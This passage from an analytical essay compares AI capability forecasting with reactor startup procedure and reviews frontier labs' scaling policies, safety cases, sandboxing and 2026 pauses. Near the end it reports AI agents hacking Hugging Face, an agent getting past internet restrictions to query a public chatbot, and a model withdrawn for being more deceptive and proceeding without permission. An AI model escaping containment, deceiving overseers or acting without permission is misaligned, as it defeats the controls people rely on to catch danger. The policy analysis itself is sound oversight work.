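Anthropic also publishes a figure that looks like a direct reading of k. Its R&D Automation Index uses internal messages and documents to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of the task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

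A share of 26% does not mean that research is 26% faster. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of work, and AI takes over 26 of them. If it does its part instantly, the other 74 days remain, and the project finishes 1.35 times as fast. If it does its part at twice human speed, the project takes 87 days and finishes only 1.15 times as fast. If people have to spend 15 days checking the results, the project takes longer than before. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

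speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/f)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and f is how much faster it does that share.

Anthropic has met this limit. Claude writes most of the company's code, but people still have to review it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that their reviews have become the bottleneck. More code from Claude does little to speed up research until reviews get faster too.

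The share can also rise because AI does extra work that people would never have bothered with. If a team completes 100 tasks and its AI agents add 35 more, the AI share is 26%, whatever the extra tasks are worth. Progress rises by 35% if they are as valuable as the old ones, but by only 3.5% if they are worth a tenth as much.

AI agents may well start with the less valuable tasks. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot clears the fruit within its reach, and its early harvest is a poor guide to how much it can pick higher up. In a test described by The Decoder, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a program for training a small language model. Volunteers had already made the program many times faster, so the remaining improvements were fairly hard to find. By METR's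 uncertain estimate, human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed. The AI models made only small contributions.

Spending is no better a guide, because it measures an input to research rather than the resulting progress. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently finds the agents useful, but if spending rises tenfold while progress only doubles, each dollar yields less progress than before.

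The index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still strong evidence that AI's role in research is changing quickly, and any k measured before the change is probably out of date. But the index would reach 100% when AI led all the work, whether the loop strength at that point was 0.5 or 2.

### The danger of extending an inverse curve to zero

A forecaster might try to avoid these problems by looking only at the pace of progress and extrapolating its inverse. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot took a similar approach to human population. They fitted a formula to about two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

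Their formula described hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with size. Under exponential growth, a population that grows 1% a year keeps growing 1% a year. Under hyperbolic growth, it grows 2% a year once it has doubled and 4% once it has doubled again. If N is the population and c a constant,

dN/dt = cN², so d(1/N)/dt = −c

The inverse of the population therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, just like an ideal 1/M plot.

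The table applies the two-reading formula from the reactor startup to rounded historical estimates of world population, treating each 30-year interval as one step.

| Year | Population (billions) | Inverse | Predicted year of infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.65 | 0.61 | – |
| 1930 | 2.07 | 0.48 | 2048 |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 0.33 | 2025 |
| 1990 | 5.32 | 0.19 | 2029 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 0.13 | 2083 |

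Someone who made this calculation in 1990 would have found the 1960 prediction almost unchanged and might have taken that as confirmation, as it would have been in the reactor example. But population growth had already peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Families were having fewer children, and the average number of births per woman has since fallen by more than half. A larger population no longer grew faster, so the relationship behind the straight line no longer held. By 2020 the growth rate was about 1%, and the predicted date had moved more than 50 years later.

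Even a 1/M plot that bends must reach zero at k = 1, but no theory required the inverse of the population to reach zero. That would have meant an infinite population, which is impossible, so the curve was certain to bend first, and nobody could tell from the earlier data when it would.

AI progress might also follow a hyperbola for a while. Suppose a measure of AI ability takes four months to double, and each doubling takes 90% as long as the last. All future doublings would then take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, by the same series that gives M. If each doubling instead takes 95% as long, the total is 80 months. The next doubling would take 3.6 months in one case and 3.8 in the other, so a difference of six days moves the predicted date by more than three years. No measure of AI ability is nearly that precise. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, which covers the forecasts that people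 revised after METR's report, warns of the same sensitivity to small changes in acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest tracking the loop strength and extrapolating to when it might cross 1. This is better than extrapolating the pace of progress, because 1 has a meaning in their model and nothing has to become infinite there. But the forecast would still need accurate readings. Suppose the loop strength was 0.3 a year ago and is now somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a narrower range than current data allow. If it is now 0.4, it has risen by 0.1 in a year and at that rate would reach 1 in six years. If it is 0.6, it has risen by 0.3 and would reach 1 in 16 months.

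## Which parts of the reactor procedure can AI developers follow?

AI developers can follow the parts of the reactor procedure that don't depend on neutron physics. Operators predict the result of each step, limit its size, measure what happens, and stop if the measurement disagrees with the prediction. Developers can do the same with a training run. But they have no formula for the remaining distance to a capability threshold, so they have to use the record of past forecasts to decide how large a step is safe.

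Developers already test their models often, and they have rules for stopping when safeguards are inadequate. Their published rules put less weight on forecasting a run's result or on treating a surprise as a reason to stop.

### Anthropic's fixed steps and their replacement

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came close to the operators' step limit. Anthropic described it as testing for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve. The interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute.)

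The policy's sixfold buffer was larger than this fourfold step. If tests showed that a model was at least a factor of six short of a threshold, a fourfold increase would leave its successor at least a factor of 1.5 short, and Anthropic would then test again.

OpenAI planned smaller steps in an early version of its framework, testing at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Another early review, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that the difference in step size could matter because in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the instructions, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If a developer tested a model just before such a change began, and the change proceeded evenly with each doubling of compute, it would be 86% complete by the next test with fourfold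 steps and 43% complete with twofold steps.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, kept the fourfold interval and extended the time limit to six months. It also began to require informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. These estimates were predictions made before a step, but they were hard to prove wrong because they were informal.

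Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model without stronger safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The February 2026 rewrite replaced the compute interval with a time interval. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

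A calendar interval allows larger steps when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, which is 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six, both within the old fourfold limit. At twice that rate, it would grow threefold in three months and ninefold in six. The separate analyses could fill some of these gaps, but only if staff had already noticed that a model was much more capable or more dangerous.

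### Checks before and during a run

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

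OpenAI's guidelines resemble good reactor practice in some respects. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, much as a critical experiment shuts down when a safety device loses power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

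Google DeepMind relies on alert thresholds for early warning. When a model reaches one, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The alert gives managers time to prepare but does not itself limit the next step.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties for models regulated under EU and California law, applies mainly to models already in use. Its risk assessments cover externally deployed models and some internal models that might evade human oversight.

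METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards are insufficient. The NRC's reasons for stopping fuel loading are broader and include any multiplication that differs from what staff expected. A developer could adopt the same rule by having staff write down, before a training run, the test scores they expect at several points in the run, with a range for each. If a score fell outside its range, they would pause until they could explain it, even if the model seemed far from every threshold.

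OpenAI's most recent proposal would make forecasting easier. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company called for industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity. Developers would show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, which developers can forecast better than any ability, so they could estimate before a training run whether it would cross a limit.

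But people would still have to choose the limits without knowing which abilities appear at which loss. Outsiders would also have trouble enforcing the limits. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, and third parties can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### How large a step would a forecast allow?

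Suppose a developer forecasts that a model will reach a threshold at training compute C, and the developer's past forecasts were typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a factor of two as one standard deviation, there is about a 16% chance that the true threshold is below C/2 and about a 2.3% chance that it is below C/4. A developer who wants a margin of two standard deviations would therefore limit the next run to C/4.

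If the typical error is a factor of f, the limit is C/f². The table shows the limit for several values of f, and how far away the forecast threshold must be before the developer can take a step of a given size.

| Typical forecast error | Largest run allowed | Distance needed for a twofold step | Distance needed for a ninefold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.25 | C/1.6 | 3 times current compute | 14 times current compute |
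| Factor of 1.5 | C/2.25 | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| Factor of 2 | C/4 | 8 times | 36 times |
| Factor of 3 | C/9 | 18 times | 81 times |

The leading developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders can't compare these limits with the usual jump between model generations. A rough substitute is Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which effective compute grows ninefold. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of two, a developer could take a ninefold step only if the threshold was forecast to be at least 36 times its current effective compute. If the forecast was 12 times, the largest step allowed would be threefold.

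Few methods can forecast an ability that far ahead. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues forecast at most 4.3 times ahead in compute, and only 1.9 times on its hardest test. At best, a developer would get its first usable forecast at about C/4, just as it reached the limit. At worst, the forecast would come at about C/2, when the developer would already have a 16% to 18% chance of having crossed the threshold.

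A reactor operator can take the next step because predictions improve as the core approaches criticality, but a developer at C/4 can't assume that its own predictions will improve. To continue to C/2 with the same margin, its typical error would have to fall from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 1.4. Otherwise, the developer would have to stay at C/4 until it had the safeguards required above the threshold. Crossing the threshold would then no longer break its rules.

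### What defeats the margin

The C/4 limit assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. More forecasts do not help if they all share the same mistake. Suppose a developer averages five forecasts, each with a typical error of a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of a factor of only 1.36, and the two-standard-deviation limit rises from C/4 to C/1.86. But if all five rely on the same misleading benchmark, their average is no better than a single forecast. The chance of crossing the threshold at C/1.86 would then be about 19%, while the developer would think it was 2.3%.

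Two forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research seem to have been too low, so a cautious developer would have gained little by averaging them. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR then found an overall acceleration of about 1.9 times, mostly due to AI.

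An unlisted source of capability can also use up the margin without any increase in training compute. If better algorithms triple efficiency each year, they use up a fourfold margin in about 15 months. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a margin measured in training compute would not have shown it.

Measuring the margin in effective compute is better, but staff can count only the improvements they know about. If a new tool helped a model at C/4 as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, the model would pass the threshold in one step.

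Reactor operators limit this problem by holding temperature and boron steady while they move the rods. A developer could avoid changing both its methods and its compute in the same run, or test each new method on a small model first. Anthropic is doing some of this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company now assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how easily people can monitor the resulting models, before using them in training.

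### Objections to working in steps

Small steps take more compute than one large step if each requires training a new model. A developer who wants to reach nine times the current compute without ever more than doubling it needs four training runs, at 2, 4, 8 and 9 times the current level. Together, these runs use 23 times the current level, while a single run would use 9. The developer can avoid most of the extra compute by pausing during a single run to test saved copies of the model.

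The tests also take time. Anthropic finished one round three days after its three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. The company concluded that the short interval led it to test often rather than thoroughly. A reasonable compromise would be to run quick tests at every step and thorough ones less often, with an extra thorough test whenever a quick result was surprising.

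Tests during training can also miss abilities that appear only after post-training or with better tools. Developers must therefore take some measurements after the step, when the model may already be dangerous. Researchers who run critical experiments have the same problem, so they work by remote control behind shielding.

OpenAI now takes a similar precaution. It trains frontier models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. It strengthened these defences after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Containment makes late testing less dangerous, but it can fail, and OpenAI writes that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

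Competition is harder to deal with, because a developer that stops may fall behind one that continues. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

Anthropic still commits to delaying highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Neither commitment applies when rivals are close behind and their safeguards are poor or unknown,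 although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, which OpenAI cites from its September pause as a reason to adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, independent testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and that regulators could block the training. Developers can tolerate some delay even without such rules, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped work voluntarily. But Amodei considers even six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

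The people who make a forecast may want the next run to go ahead. With a typical error of a factor of two, a ninefold step is allowed if the forecast threshold is 36 times away but not if it is 30 times away. An analyst could move the forecast from 30 to 36 by choosing a slightly different floor for the scaling law. A developer can make this harder by recording each forecast before the run and publishing it with the result afterwards. It can also act on the least favourable of several forecasts, as the staff in Brazil did with their three detectors.

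Outsiders need access to the data to check any of this. The managers who can veto a run at OpenAI all work for the company that wants the model. METR had extensive access at Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact what METR published. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a real danger, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing information.

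### What made developers stop in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents and tests of existing models, not forecasts from a curve. In August, it paused some internal work with Astra after testing the model. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

The September pause resembles stopping a fuel loading because safety equipment has failed, and OpenAI was right to stop. But such an incident reveals a weakness in containment only after a model has got through it, and is little help in estimating how far the next model is from a capability threshold.

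OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to proceed with a task without asking permission. It was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused. Staff compared a new measurement with an earlier one and cancelled the release when the result was worse. They measured the model's behaviour, not its distance from a capability threshold, and did not stop developing its successors. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

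At the end of the year, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment first, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Expectations about future models may also have influenced it, since three weeks earlier Anthropic had used them to conclude that it had met its threshold for automated research. Of these four decisions, this was the only one a company made before the training in question had begun.
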